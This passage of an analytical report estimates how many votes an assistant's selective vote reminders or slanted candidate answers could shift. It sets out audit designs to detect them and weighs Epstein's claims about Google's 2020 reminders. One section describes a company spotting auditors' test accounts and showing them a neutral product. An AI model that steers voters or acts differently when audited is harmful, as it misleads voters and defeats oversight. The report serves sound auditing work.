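The estimate so far assumes that the company knows every user's politics. If it has to guess, and guesses correctly for a share p of each side's supporters, it reminds that share of A's supporters and mistakenly reminds a share 1 − p of B's. The shift is then 3,900 × (2p − 1) votes, because each mistaken reminder to a B supporter cancels a correct one to an A supporter. At 90% accuracy the margin moves by about 3,150 votes, at 80% by 2,400 and at 70% by 1,600. At 50%, which is no better than random guessing, the margin doesn't move.

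A company could also remind only the users it was sure supported A. If it reached 40% of A's supporters and 2% of B's, the shift would be about 1,500 votes. That is slightly less than if it guessed every user's preference with 70% accuracy, but far fewer of B's supporters would get a reminder, so fewer could report it.

There seems to be no published figure for how accurately a commercial assistant could sort its users by party. Some users tell an assistant how they vote, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies have added memory features that keep details about a user from one conversation to the next (Metaxa and Engler, 2026, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*). But a stored statement may not show which side a reminder would help. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian interviewed by NPR, told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican but chooses a Democrat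 or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. Most users never discuss an election with an assistant, so a company would have to infer their party from weaker clues such as location, age or interests.

The shift also depends on net loyalty. People who need a reminder may be less attached to their party than regular voters are. If 85 of every 100 extra voters chose A and 15 chose B, net loyalty would be 0.7 and the shift would be about 3,100 votes.

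### A reminder sent to everyone

A uniform reminder moves the margin only if the users lean one way, and chatbot users barely do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Their sample contained slightly more Democrats, so about 50% of users were Democrats and 45% Republicans. With those shares, reminding all 3.5 million users in the imaginary state would add about 390 votes to the Democratic margin, a tenth of the effect of reminding one side alone. Most of that small lean exists because slightly more adults are Democrats, not because Democrats are more likely to use chatbots.

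A single product's users could lean further toward one party. If they split 55 to 45, a uniform reminder would move about 790 votes. ChatGPT's users could lean that far because they are young, but the survey's party figures cover users of chatbots in general.

### People who have already voted

A reminder adds a vote only when it reaches someone who would otherwise not have voted, so the estimate should not shrink in proportion to the number of people who vote early. Suppose turnout without the reminder would be 50%, and half of those voters vote early. About 440,000 of the 1.75 million A supporters will then have voted before the reminder arrives on election day, but all 875,000 who were going to abstain can still vote. An effect of 0.25 points means that the reminder brings out 4,375 of these abstainers, or one in 200.

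The trials' estimates are also averages that already include early voters, so subtracting early voters and then applying a trial's effect to everyone else would discount for them twice.

Spillover within households would increase the shift. The Swedish text-message trial estimated spillover at half the direct effect. At that rate, the shift would rise from 3,900 to about 5,900 votes if every reminded user lived with one other person who also supported A and received no reminder. The likely increase is much smaller because many users live alone, with other users or with people who disagree with them.

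### How many voters ask about candidates

Slanted answers have a far smaller audience than reminders, though survey estimates of its size vary widely. In a February 2026 poll cited by Metaxa and Engler, 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports only 15% for a similar question about candidates, which the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May. In October, the Pew Research Center asked about actual use and found that 8% of people were using chatbots to look for election information.

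The October figure is the best starting point. It describes behaviour close to the election, whereas people who answered "somewhat likely" in spring may not have followed through. It also comes from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling, while Change Research found its respondents through online advertisements and text messages. Still, the 8% includes people who only wanted to know how to vote, and the share may have grown in the last weeks of the campaign. The figure is higher for Britain, where 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election, according to Metaxa and Engler. All of these American surveys took place before the midterms, so a survey afterwards could establish how many Americans had consulted an assistant before voting.

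In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and 56% said they never used one for information about politics. Republicans, Democrats and independents gave similar answers. Answers varied more by age, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable using a chatbot this way, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over.

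Those who do ask sometimes get a direct recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. The example shows how directly an answer can bear on a vote, but it isn't evidence of a slant, because the advice followed from the voter's stated aim. On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) also reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

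### Slanted answers about candidates

Suppose that 60% of the state's eligible voters vote, that 8% of those who do ask the assistant about the candidates before voting, and that its answers favour side A. The starting value of s is 1.3%, the estimate for one bot in the 2024 American trial. Three discounts then adjust it to ordinary use.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible voters | | 7,000,000 people |
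| Share who vote | 60% | 4,200,000 people |
| Share of voters who ask about candidates | 8% | 336,000 people |
| Net share who switch after a laboratory conversation | 1.3% | 4,368 switches |
| Fewer people open to change among those who ask | × 0.6 | 2,621 switches |
| Fading before the vote | × 0.5 | 1,310 switches |
| Less attention and a milder slant | × 0.5 | 655 switches |
| Votes of margin per switch | × 2 | about 1,300 votes |

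The first discount comes from the May poll. Caucus AI reports that 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional election expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of all voters. Undecided voters are therefore only about 0.6 times as common among people who ask chatbots about candidates as in the electorate. The trial's 1.3% is already an average over people with firm and weak opinions, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the share of undecided voters. The 0.6 is somewhat too low, because it assumes that only undecided voters can be moved, and the trial's bots also moved some committed voters.

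The other two discounts, each one half, are guesses within a wide range. For fading, a third of the effect remained after six weeks, but nearly all of it would remain if the conversation took place on the eve of the election, and one half falls between the two. For attention and slant, a written message in the British trial had about 70% of a conversation's effect. One half is somewhat lower because an ordinary answer would argue less forcefully than that message did.

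Without any of the three discounts, the scenario would give about 8,700 votes, nearly seven times as many. The share of people who ask matters even more. The result would be about 500 votes if only the 3% who wanted suggestions about choosing a candidate received slanted answers, and about 6,400 with the 39% from the February poll. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the input with the widest range changes the result most. For slanted answers that is currently the number of people who ask, and for reminders it is the effect on turnout, because surveys give a fairly good estimate of how many people a reminder could reach.

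The estimate also depends on the type of contest. If s is 4.6%, as in the Canadian trial, the scenario gives about 4,600 votes. Contests for state courts and other lesser offices may be closer to the Canadian case, and voters in them have the fewest other sources of information. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage.

A slant in search engines' AI summaries could reach many more people. In Caucus AI's poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results. If the two habits are unrelated, about 37% of voters could see a summary about a candidate, and the same calculation gives roughly 6,000 votes. But Google doesn't always show a summary. Tests for States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that it began replacing many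 written answers to election questions with lists of links in February 2026. Glancing at a summary is also likely to affect a person less than asking an assistant a question and reading the reply.

### Comparison with real margins

The reminder scenario's 3,900 votes are 0.09% of the 4.2 million votes cast, and the framing scenario's 1,300 are 0.03%. Percentages allow comparison with contests of different sizes. The margins in the table come from official results.

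| Contest | Margin in votes | Margin as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| President, Florida, 2000 | 537 | 0.009% |
| State Supreme Court, North Carolina, 2024 | 734 | 0.01% |
| US House, California's 13th district, 2024 | 187 | 0.09% |
| US Senate, Pennsylvania, 2024 | 15,115 | 0.2% |
| President, Wisconsin, 2024 | 29,397 | 0.9% |

Either scenario would have been enough to reverse the Florida and North Carolina results. The reminder scenario is almost exactly the size of the margin in the California district and less than half the margin in Pennsylvania. Even Resistbot's effect of 1.8 points, which would move the margin by about 0.7% of the votes, would not have reversed the Wisconsin result. Treatment of this kind could therefore decide an extremely close contest, but most statewide elections are not nearly that close.

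A company also couldn't know in advance which contest would end with a margin of a few hundred votes. Polls often miss the final margin by several points, which is dozens of times the shift in either scenario. To have a good chance of deciding a contest, the company would have to favour one side in many states at once. The whole country has about 35 times as many eligible voters as the imaginary state, so the reminder scenario would move about 140,000 votes nationwide. That is a small fraction of the 2 to 3 million extra votes that Epstein and colleagues extrapolated from their simulated Facebook, and the company would have to withhold reminders from tens of millions of people to achieve it.

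### Comparison with whole campaigns

Presidential campaigns bring out far more voters than a reminder could. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler estimated how much the Obama and Romney campaigns together raised turnout in 2012. They compared people who lived in the same television market but on opposite sides of a state border, such as residents of Colorado and Wyoming in the Denver market. Both groups saw the same television advertisements, but only those in the battleground state received heavy canvassing, mail and phone calls. They estimated that the campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states and brought out about 2.6 million extra voters nationwide.

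The method assumes that people on the two sides of a border would otherwise have voted at the same rate. This would be wrong if living in a battleground state itself made people keener to vote, but Enos and Fowler found no difference in political interest before the campaign began and no difference in turnout in 2010.

In the imaginary state, an effect of 7.5 points would mean 525,000 extra voters, 120 times as many as the 4,375 whom the selective reminder brings out. But each campaign mobilised its own supporters, so most of their effect on the margin cancelled out. If 50.4% of the campaigns' extra voters supported A and 49.6% supported B, their combined effect on the margin would be no larger than the reminder's. A reminder sent only to one side's supporters is not offset in this way unless the other side responds.

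Small contacts can add up to an effect this large. Enos and Fowler cite averages from more than 200 experiments, in which canvassing raised turnout by 1.0 point, mail by 0.7 and phone calls by 0.4. In Nevada, the Romney campaign attempted about five calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and 0.5 visits for every eligible voter. If the average effects add together, these contacts would raise turnout by about 3 points, and a similar effort by the Obama campaign would bring the total to 6. Enos and Fowler found no sign that additional contacts became less effective. If the same is true of an assistant, repeated reminders could have several times the effect of one. VoteAmerica's 2020 texts give reason for doubt, because they had no detectable effect even though many recipients got several.

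B's campaign could offset the reminder's effect at a modest price. If each call raises the recipient's chance of voting by 0.4 percentage points, the campaign would need about 1.1 million calls to bring out 4,375 supporters of its own. At 30 cents each, the 2008 price that Enos and Fowler use, the calls would cost about $330,000. If calls lost as much of their effect in a high-profile election as the most affected kinds of contact do, the cost would be nearer $1.4 million, which is still affordable in a large statewide race. But B's campaign would spend this money only if it knew about the reminder.

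## What an audit must measure and how many observations it needs

An auditor who suspects a company of sending selective reminders can compare what share of each side's supporters the company reminded to vote (the treatment) or what share of them then voted (the outcome). Only a difference in outcome changes an election, but a difference in treatment is far easier to measure. If a company always reminds one side and never the other, the gap is 100 percentage points in reminders but perhaps 0.25 points in turnout.

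### How many observations a comparison needs

To detect a difference between two rates, an auditor needs about this many independent observations in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, written as fractions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

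If a reminder raises turnout from 60% to 60.25%, the term in square brackets is about 0.48 and the squared difference is 0.00000625, so the auditor needs about 600,000 people per group. If an assistant reminds 50% of side A's supporters and 40% of side B's, the term in brackets barely changes, but the squared difference is 0.01, so 385 observations per group are enough. The gap in reminders is 40 times the gap in turnout, and the required sample size falls by roughly the square of that ratio.

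| What the auditor compares | Rates | Observations per group |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 60.25% and 60% | about 600,000 |
| Reminders | 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
| Reminders | 50% and 40% | 385 |
| Reminders | 50% and 20% | 36 |

The formula is unreliable for very small groups, but an auditor can count the possibilities directly instead. Suppose that five test accounts imitate A's supporters and five imitate B's, and that every A account gets a reminder and no B account does. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten accounts get reminders, and only two of them divide the accounts exactly by party. If politics made no difference, the chance of such a split would be 2 in 252, which gives a p-value of about 0.008, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Four accounts per side would give 0.029, which is still low enough, but three would give 0.1.

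If a cautious company reminded 40% of A's supporters and 2% of B's, as in one scenario above, an auditor would need about 20 accounts per side to detect the difference. Ten or forty accounts can show that a company treats the two sides differently, but not how many real users it treats that way, because the accounts may not closely resemble those users.

To detect slanted answers, the auditor can score each answer on a scale from favouring A to favouring B and compare the groups' average scores. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes about 63 answers per group, and detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390. The people or software doing the scoring should not know which identity received which answer.

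### Why election returns are not enough

In the imaginary state, a selective reminder with an effect of 0.25 points brings out 4,375 extra voters and raises overall turnout by 0.06 points. Turnout and party shares change by much more than that between elections, so nobody could recognise the reminder's effect in the election results.

Official voter files list millions of voters, which is a large enough sample, but they do not record who uses an assistant or who received a reminder. Even with that information, an auditor would still need a randomly chosen group of A's supporters who got no reminder, and only the company can create one. An outside auditor therefore has to measure the reminders themselves and estimate their effect on turnout from trials such as Vote.org's.

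### Repeated queries from the same account

The formula assumes that each observation is independent, but answers to the same account tend to resemble one another. Suppose that an auditor runs 20 accounts and sends 50 queries from each. If the correlation between results from the same account is 0.2, the 1,000 results are worth

1,000 ÷ [1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2] = 93

independent observations. Sending ten times as many queries from the same accounts would raise this only to 99. Spreading the original 1,000 queries over 200 accounts, with five each, would raise it to about 556. More accounts therefore help much more than more queries.

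Companies' experiments are one cause of this correlation. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users a different version of its product to see how they respond. If the company assigns an account to a version with a voting reminder, all 50 of that account's queries may produce the reminder. An auditor who counted the queries separately would treat one random assignment as 50 independent observations.

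Asking an assistant the same question about immigration a hundred times averages out the random variation in its answers, but does not show how it would answer other questions, such as ones about taxes, health care or the candidates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore gives a sample-size formula that treats the number of questions and the number of answers to each as separate quantities.

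### Testing many differences at once

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the company treats everyone alike. Holm's correction reduces that chance to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies these corrections to every comparison, so researchers can't correct for only the ones they choose to report.

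Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of observations an audit needs. With 20 comparisons, the strictest significance threshold is 0.0025, and detecting a difference between reminder rates of 50% and 40% takes about 730 observations per group instead of 385. If all five accounts on one side received a reminder and none of the five on the other did, the difference would no longer be significant, but the same pattern with six accounts per side would be.

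Making only one overall comparison avoids this problem but can hide real differences. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an account's apparent age, gender or location changed what the social network X showed it. The average effects were mostly close to zero. But when they estimated more than 250 effects for particular kinds of user, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and some went in opposite directions. Any one of these results could be a false alarm, so they relied on a joint test of whether all the effects were zero. An auditor of vote reminders should decide in advance which groups to examine, for example each party's supporters in each state.

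### Differences that track party

Reminder rates can differ between parties even when the company ignores politics. Suppose it reminds 80% of users in one state and 20% in another, because the first has a registration deadline that week. If 70% of A's supporters in the sample live in the first state and 70% of B's in the second, 62% of A's supporters will get a reminder, compared with 38% of B's, even though the company treats both sides alike within each state. If it reminds the second state's users when their deadline approaches, the gap will disappear over the whole campaign.

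Age, device and language can produce similar gaps that do not disappear. If only the iPhone app shows a reminder, and A's supporters are more likely to own iPhones, the reminder will help A. Comparing iPhone users only with other iPhone users would show that the company did not select by party, but would hide the effect on the margin. An auditor should therefore report both the overall gap between the parties' supporters, which shows who gained, and the gap among otherwise similar users, which helps to show why.

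An assistant could also respond to indirect clues about a user's party, such as occupation, and an audit that used only explicit statements of party could not detect this. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how stored notes about a user affect the sources an AI model cites. One note identified the user as a college professor and another as a real estate broker. American professors lean strongly Democratic and brokers lean Republican, but these notes had no significant effect on the political balance of the sources.

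### Random identities, matched pairs and placebos

Auditors can best guard against such differences by assigning political identities at random, as turnout experiments assign messages. They can create accounts with varied ages, devices and locations, then randomly choose which will follow one party's politicians and which the other's. The method resembles older discrimination tests, in which researchers sent employers matching job applications under different names. Auditors can't do this with volunteers, who bring their own politics and histories. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that audits with volunteers lack experimental control.

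Matched pairs make a comparison more precise. The auditor asks the same question at the same time under two identities and analyses the difference within each pair, which removes variation due to the question. To compare rates of 65% and 60%, two separate groups would need about 1,470 observations each. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.3, 1,028 pairs are enough, according to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). The paper also found that, with three of five common formulas and tools, an adjustment for the correlation that looks correct gives only half the required number. An auditor who used that number could miss a real difference because the audit was too small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

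Hagar paired each answer a model gave when it had a note about the user with one it gave without the note, keeping the question and the order of the search results the same. He then used a paired randomisation test, in which a computer randomly swaps the labels "note" and "no note" within pairs and recalculates the average difference. The computer does this 100,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Hagar also ran the trials in random order, so that an unannounced update to a model could not affect one condition more than another.

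A placebo comparison shows how large a difference can appear when politics plays no part. Hagar's placebo was a note saying that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect when averaged over six models, but in one model it shifted the first three sources to the right by slightly more than the average effect of a note identifying the user as a Republican. Hagar made about 30 comparisons between the placebo and no note, so one or two apparent effects would be expected by chance. Without the placebo, a similar result for a political note in a single model could easily look like evidence of slant.

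Auditors of search engines use duplicate accounts for the same purpose. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) set up two identical accounts in each experiment, treated any difference between their results as noise, and counted only larger differences as personalisation. They also ran each search on all accounts at the same moment and waited 11 minutes before the next, because Google's results could reflect a search made in the previous ten minutes. An auditor of reminders could add a second placebo by counting notices unrelated to elections. If A's accounts also receive more announcements of new features, the company may simply be sending more notices to active users.

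Finally, the auditor should register a plan before collecting data, stating what counts as a reminder, how many accounts will run, when they will stop and which comparison is the main one. Otherwise the auditor could keep searching until some message on some day happened to favour one side. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), which tested how Google and Facebook enforced their political-advertising policies, recommends simulating the whole study first to check whether the planned sample is large enough.

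### Testing whether a platform treats counterfactual users alike

A regulator could turn such comparisons into a legal requirement. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposed a test for rules of the form "the platform must behave similarly towards these two users". The two users are hypothetical and differ only in a chosen respect, such as political leaning. The auditor submits both to the platform's algorithm and compares the resulting feeds, without seeing how the algorithm works or using any real person's data.

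Cen and Shah define similarity by what the feeds could lead people to do. Their test considers two identical people who see different feeds and then face the same decisions, including how to vote. The platform passes if nobody could confidently tell from those decisions that the feeds came from different inputs. Cen and Shah show that, under certain assumptions, an auditor can run this test by estimating the mix of content in each feed and comparing the estimates, without observing any decisions.

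In the simplest case, the estimate is the share of posts that favour one candidate. The platform fails if

(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>)² ÷ [s<sub>1</sub>(1 − s<sub>1</sub>)] ≥ 2 × 3.84 ÷ m

where s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the shares in the two feeds, m is the number of posts in each, and 3.84 is the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate. If half of the left-leaning user's 100 posts favour the candidate, the platform fails when the right-leaning user's share is 36% or lower, or 64% or higher. With 1,000 posts per feed, a gap of about 4.4 points is enough.

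Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the guarantee holds only for very long feeds and assumes that posts are independent draws from a fixed mix. A platform can also pass by making its feeds more varied, which makes a difference in the average harder to detect. Cen and Shah regard this as a benefit because it encourages platforms to show a wider range of views. But a platform could use it to hide a slant, unless the auditor collected longer feeds.

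The test would also miss a selective reminder if the auditor applied it to the whole feed. If A's feed has one reminder among 100 posts and B's has none, the gap is 1 percentage point, far below the threshold. The auditor would have to examine reminders separately, across many pairs of users.

A later version, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023), compares each user's feed with a baseline for the same user, such as posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. This would supply the baseline that Zittrain said feeds lacked. The later version also limits the total risk of false alarms, so an auditor who tested 100 users and wanted a total risk of at most 5% would allow 0.05% for each. But a baseline of friends' posts contains no company reminders for either side, so the original comparison between paired users is better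 suited to finding selective reminders.

### When a company recognises an audit

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can check beforehand that it will pass an audit if it knows which hypothetical users the auditor will submit. Audits that use test accounts have a similar weakness, because these accounts are often new, have little history and behave alike. A company may identify them and show them a neutral version of its product. It may also change its behaviour for everyone once it learns of an audit, which could protect voters, but the audit would then not measure how the company behaved before.

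Researchers therefore often hide that they are running test accounts, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). Morosini and colleagues created their accounts at different times, added human-like pauses and connected each one through an internet address that matched its supposed location. An auditor should also keep the questions and dates secret until the data are complete. The auditor can still register the plan, because a registry can hold a time-stamped copy privately and publish it later.

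If the company recognizes the auditor's accounts, a real difference usually becomes harder to find, so recognition weakens a result of "no difference" more than a positive one. Recognition can still create a false difference if the company blocks more of one side's accounts, for example because the auditor created them all on the same day. The auditor should also randomly assign each account's creation date, device and internet address, and report how many accounts each side lost.

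Auditors can check the results from test accounts against those from real volunteers, whose accounts have genuine histories and are harder for a company to single out. If volunteers saw a partisan gap in reminders and test accounts did not, the company might have recognised the test accounts, or volunteers from different parties might also have differed in age, location or something else. The company's records of who was eligible for the reminder could show which explanation is right.

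## The claim that Google sent vote reminders only to liberals

The best-known accusation of selective reminding rests on a volunteer panel. In autumn 2020 Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a Californian non-profit, recruited 733 registered voters in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina. Software on their computers recorded what search engines and social networks showed them. Epstein reported that for several days Google's home page showed a vote reminder to the panel's liberals but to none of its conservatives. If he was right, something close to Zittrain's scenario occurred in a presidential election.

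### What Epstein reported in 2020

The fullest early account is in a United States Senate (2020) letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dated 5 November, two days after the election. In it, the Republican senators Ron Johnson, Ted Cruz and Mike Lee quoted Epstein at length. He said that only his liberal volunteers received vote reminders on Google's home page between 26 October, when his system became fully operational, and 29 October. He said that all the volunteers received them from midnight on the 29th until the end of election day.

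The senators reminded Pichai of his assurance that Google would not "politically tilt anything one way or the other" and wrote that this now appeared untrue. They gave him until 12 November to reply. Lee's comment in the Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *Senators Ask Google CEO to Explain Apparent Election-Related Disparities* (2020) was more cautious, beginning "If it is true".

Epstein put the split more starkly in an interview quoted in The Western Journal's *Expert*, saying that every volunteer who identified as liberal saw the reminder and no conservative did, "100 percent versus zero percent". When the interviewer raised the possibility of an error, he said he did not know how to answer and could not say for sure what people around the country were getting. *Big Tech’s Influence on Public Viewpoint and Elections Through Targeted Messaging* (Christina Kim, 2020) reports that he also said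 he was explaining his data and not making allegations.

### Google's answer

No direct reply from Google to the senators appears to be public. *Our work on the 2020 U.S. election*, published a month later by Google's director of trust and safety, Amanda Storey (2020), is the closest thing to an answer. She wrote that Google had shown "how to register" and "how to vote" reminders to "all our U.S. users" on Search, Maps and YouTube, and that people had seen them more than 2 billion times.

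Storey's statement, which is only the company's own account, contradicts any suggestion that Google left conservatives out for the whole campaign. But it would still be true if conservatives had received the home-page reminder four days later than liberals, because she did not say when each reminder started or who was eligible on each day.

### How many people the panel observed

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a split of 100% to 0%, even in very small groups. But Epstein did not say in the letter or these interviews how many people in each group opened Google's home page on those four days. Kim describes the panel as a fairly even mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents, which would mean about 240 of each. Many may never have opened the page, since people can search from the browser's address bar.

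A perfect split is also hard to produce on purpose, because Google would have had to infer each volunteer's politics. If its guesses were right 95% of the time, it would have about a 0.6% chance of sorting 50 liberals and 50 conservatives without a mistake. So either Google's guesses were nearly perfect, the panel observed only a few people, or something other than politics separated the two groups.

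The table lists ordinary causes that could produce a gap, and the comparison that would test each of them.

| Possible cause | How it could separate the groups | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Browser or device | The reminder appears only in some browsers, which liberals use more | Compare people with the same browser and device |
| Sign-in status | Google shows signed-in users a different page | Compare signed-in users with each other, and signed-out users likewise |
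| Location | The reminder starts on different days in the three states | Compare the groups within each state |
| Time of visit | One group opens the page before the reminder goes live | Compare visits in the same hour |
| Cached page | The browser displays a stored copy without the reminder | Reload the page from Google's servers |
| Recording software | One group has a version that fails to capture the reminder | Check the recordings against volunteers' screenshots |

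Epstein mentioned none of these tests in the letter or the interviews. In fairness to him, most of these causes would produce only a partial gap. Some conservatives use the same browser and live in the same state as liberals, so a difference in browsers or start dates would not normally leave every conservative without a reminder. A fault in recording or labelling the data could produce a complete gap if it affected one whole group.

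Epstein's later description is hard to reconcile with his first. In a talk published by the Gatestone Institute, he said that moderates had seen the highest level of home-page reminders, followed by liberals and then conservatives. If only liberals saw the reminder for four days and everybody saw it for the next five, liberals should have come first. That ranking may have covered a longer period, since he also said that some people saw reminders for months, or it may have counted views, in which case the group that opened the page most often would lead. But in another piece for the Gatestone Institute, he repeated that the reminders had gone "just to liberals". A table of volunteers, visits and reminders for each group and day would show whether the two accounts agree.

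*America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's (2023) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites a 15-minute conference video from 2021 for the 2020 monitoring and lists a 2022 conference paper among its references. His laboratory experiments, by contrast, have appeared in journals. No independent team seems to have reanalysed the reminder data.

### Whether Google reacted to exposure

Epstein believes he made Google stop sending the reminder only to liberals. On 29 October he sent material about the project to Ebony Bowden, a reporter at the New York Post, assuming that Google could read the newspaper's e-mail. Late that night the Post dropped her article and the reminder began to reach everyone. In the Gatestone talk he added that the newspaper had asked Google for comment before printing, which would be a simpler way for Google to have learned of the story.

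The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits a change Google had already planned. A company might well extend a vote reminder to everyone in the last few days before an election, and midnight is a natural time for a scheduled change. The panel had been fully running for only four days, so it offers little evidence of how often Google changed the reminder when nobody was threatening to expose it. Google's internal schedule could show which explanation is right. If staff had set the change before 29 October, the e-mail did not cause it.

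In his 2023 testimony, Epstein instead credited the senators, saying that Google stopped sending partisan reminders on "that very day", meaning 5 November, the date of their letter. The election was over by then, and according to his own account in the letter, the change had come a week earlier.

He also regards Georgia's Senate run-offs as proof that pressure works. More than a thousand volunteers there recorded almost no bias in Google's search results and no vote reminders from Google, although Facebook was sending many. Google may have backed down, or it may not have planned home-page reminders for a contest in one state. Because neither liberals nor conservatives received a reminder, the Georgia data can't show whether Google had earlier chosen recipients by their politics.

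### The claim about registration reminders in 2024

By May 2024 the panel had grown to more than 14,500 registered voters in all 50 states. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a Texas Senate committee, Epstein (2024) said Google was sending "register-to-vote" reminders to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. Creighton (2024) quoted the same ratio in August in *Leading internet expert Robert Epstein believes Google meddles in Australian politics*. In October, according to NewsBusters' *Epstein Shocks Kennedy Jr, Shares Disturbing Influence Google Has on Elections* (2024), Epstein said the ratio also applied to reminders to mail a ballot and to go and vote.

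A ratio is hard to assess without the underlying rates. Rates of 50% and 20% differ by a factor of two and a half, and so do rates of 0.5% and 0.2%. An auditor could detect the first gap with 36 people per group, but the second would take about 6,100 per group, more than the panel would have had in each group if a third of it supported each party. The word "rate" is also ambiguous. If Epstein meant reminders per person, Democrats could have a higher rate because they opened the home page more often, even if Google treated every visit alike. Differences in state registration deadlines could also create a gap, unless he compared Democrats and Republicans in the same state.

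The project's public dashboard, Digital Shield's *“Ephemeral Experiences” Captured*, has graphs of political bias in search results, but its text contains no counts of reminders by party. Creighton asked Google Australia for comment and printed no reply. Before the 2024 election, Google said its search feature on how to register to vote was available to all users in the United States. People find that feature by searching, so Google's statement does not establish how often the company showed unrequested reminders to each party's supporters.

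### Criticism of the earlier panel

Independent critics have focused mostly on Epstein's first panel, which recorded search results for 95 people in 2016. Epstein concluded from it that Google's results favoured Hillary Clinton. Business Insider asked several scholars about this work in 2019, after Donald Trump had cited it. Justin Levitt of Loyola Law School objected that Epstein had discarded data from Gmail users, whose results showed far less bias than other users'. Levitt also suggested that a pro-Clinton lean in the results might reflect what news organisations were publishing.

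Epstein explained the Gmail data by saying that some of those users' searches looked automated, and that Google might have identified the volunteers through their e-mail and shown them neutral results. He also rejects test accounts. He said in the Gatestone talk that Google could easily recognise an anonymous computer and would send it nothing biased.

His concern is reasonable, because companies can recognise auditors. But he treats bias as evidence against Google and the absence of bias as evidence that Google spotted the observer, so no result could count in Google's favour. He could have avoided this by deciding before the study how to treat Gmail users and publishing separate results for them and for everyone else. The same question applies to the 2020 reminders, because sign-in status is one ordinary explanation for a gap in who saw them.

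Epstein answered other critics in *4 Things to Know About Trump's New Voter Fraud Claim* (Fred Lucas, 2019). He responded to the complaint that the panel was tiny by saying that it had preserved 13,207 searches and 98,044 web pages, and that the bias was significant at the 0.001 level. This only partly answers the objection, because the searches came from just 95 people and were not all independent observations. His answer to Levitt's point about the news was stronger. Crowd workers who rated the pages found a pro-Clinton lean in Google's results but not in those of Bing or Yahoo, which drew on the same press. Still, the engines may have differed in how highly they ranked large news sites, without any political aim.

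He also said that two scientific conferences had reviewed his method, and that the project was developing a monitoring system, not conducting a scientific experiment. Google said it had "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". This denial was about search results, and Google made it a year before the claim about reminders.

*This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) quoted another scholar, Srinivasan, who was not convinced that search engines victimise Republicans but wanted more research on how they shape users' views.

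### The experiments on targeted messages

Epstein's laboratory work addresses a different question, which is how much a message could change the opinions of people who receive it. Epstein, Tyagi and Wang, in *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* (2023), ran four randomised experiments with 2,133 eligible American voters. The participants read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2019, chosen because Americans would have no opinion of them, and then looked through a simulated Twitter feed that was balanced overall. In some groups, invented news alerts from Twitter interrupted the feed, announcing, for example, that a candidate had just been charged with a crime or was up for a prestigious award.

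The alerts shifted voting preferences by as much as 87% towards the candidate they favoured, and only 2.1% of the people who saw them were aware of any bias. The experiments are good evidence that dramatic news can sway people who know almost nothing else about the candidates, and that recipients seldom notice that the selection is one-sided. The anonymised raw data are public, so others can check the analysis.

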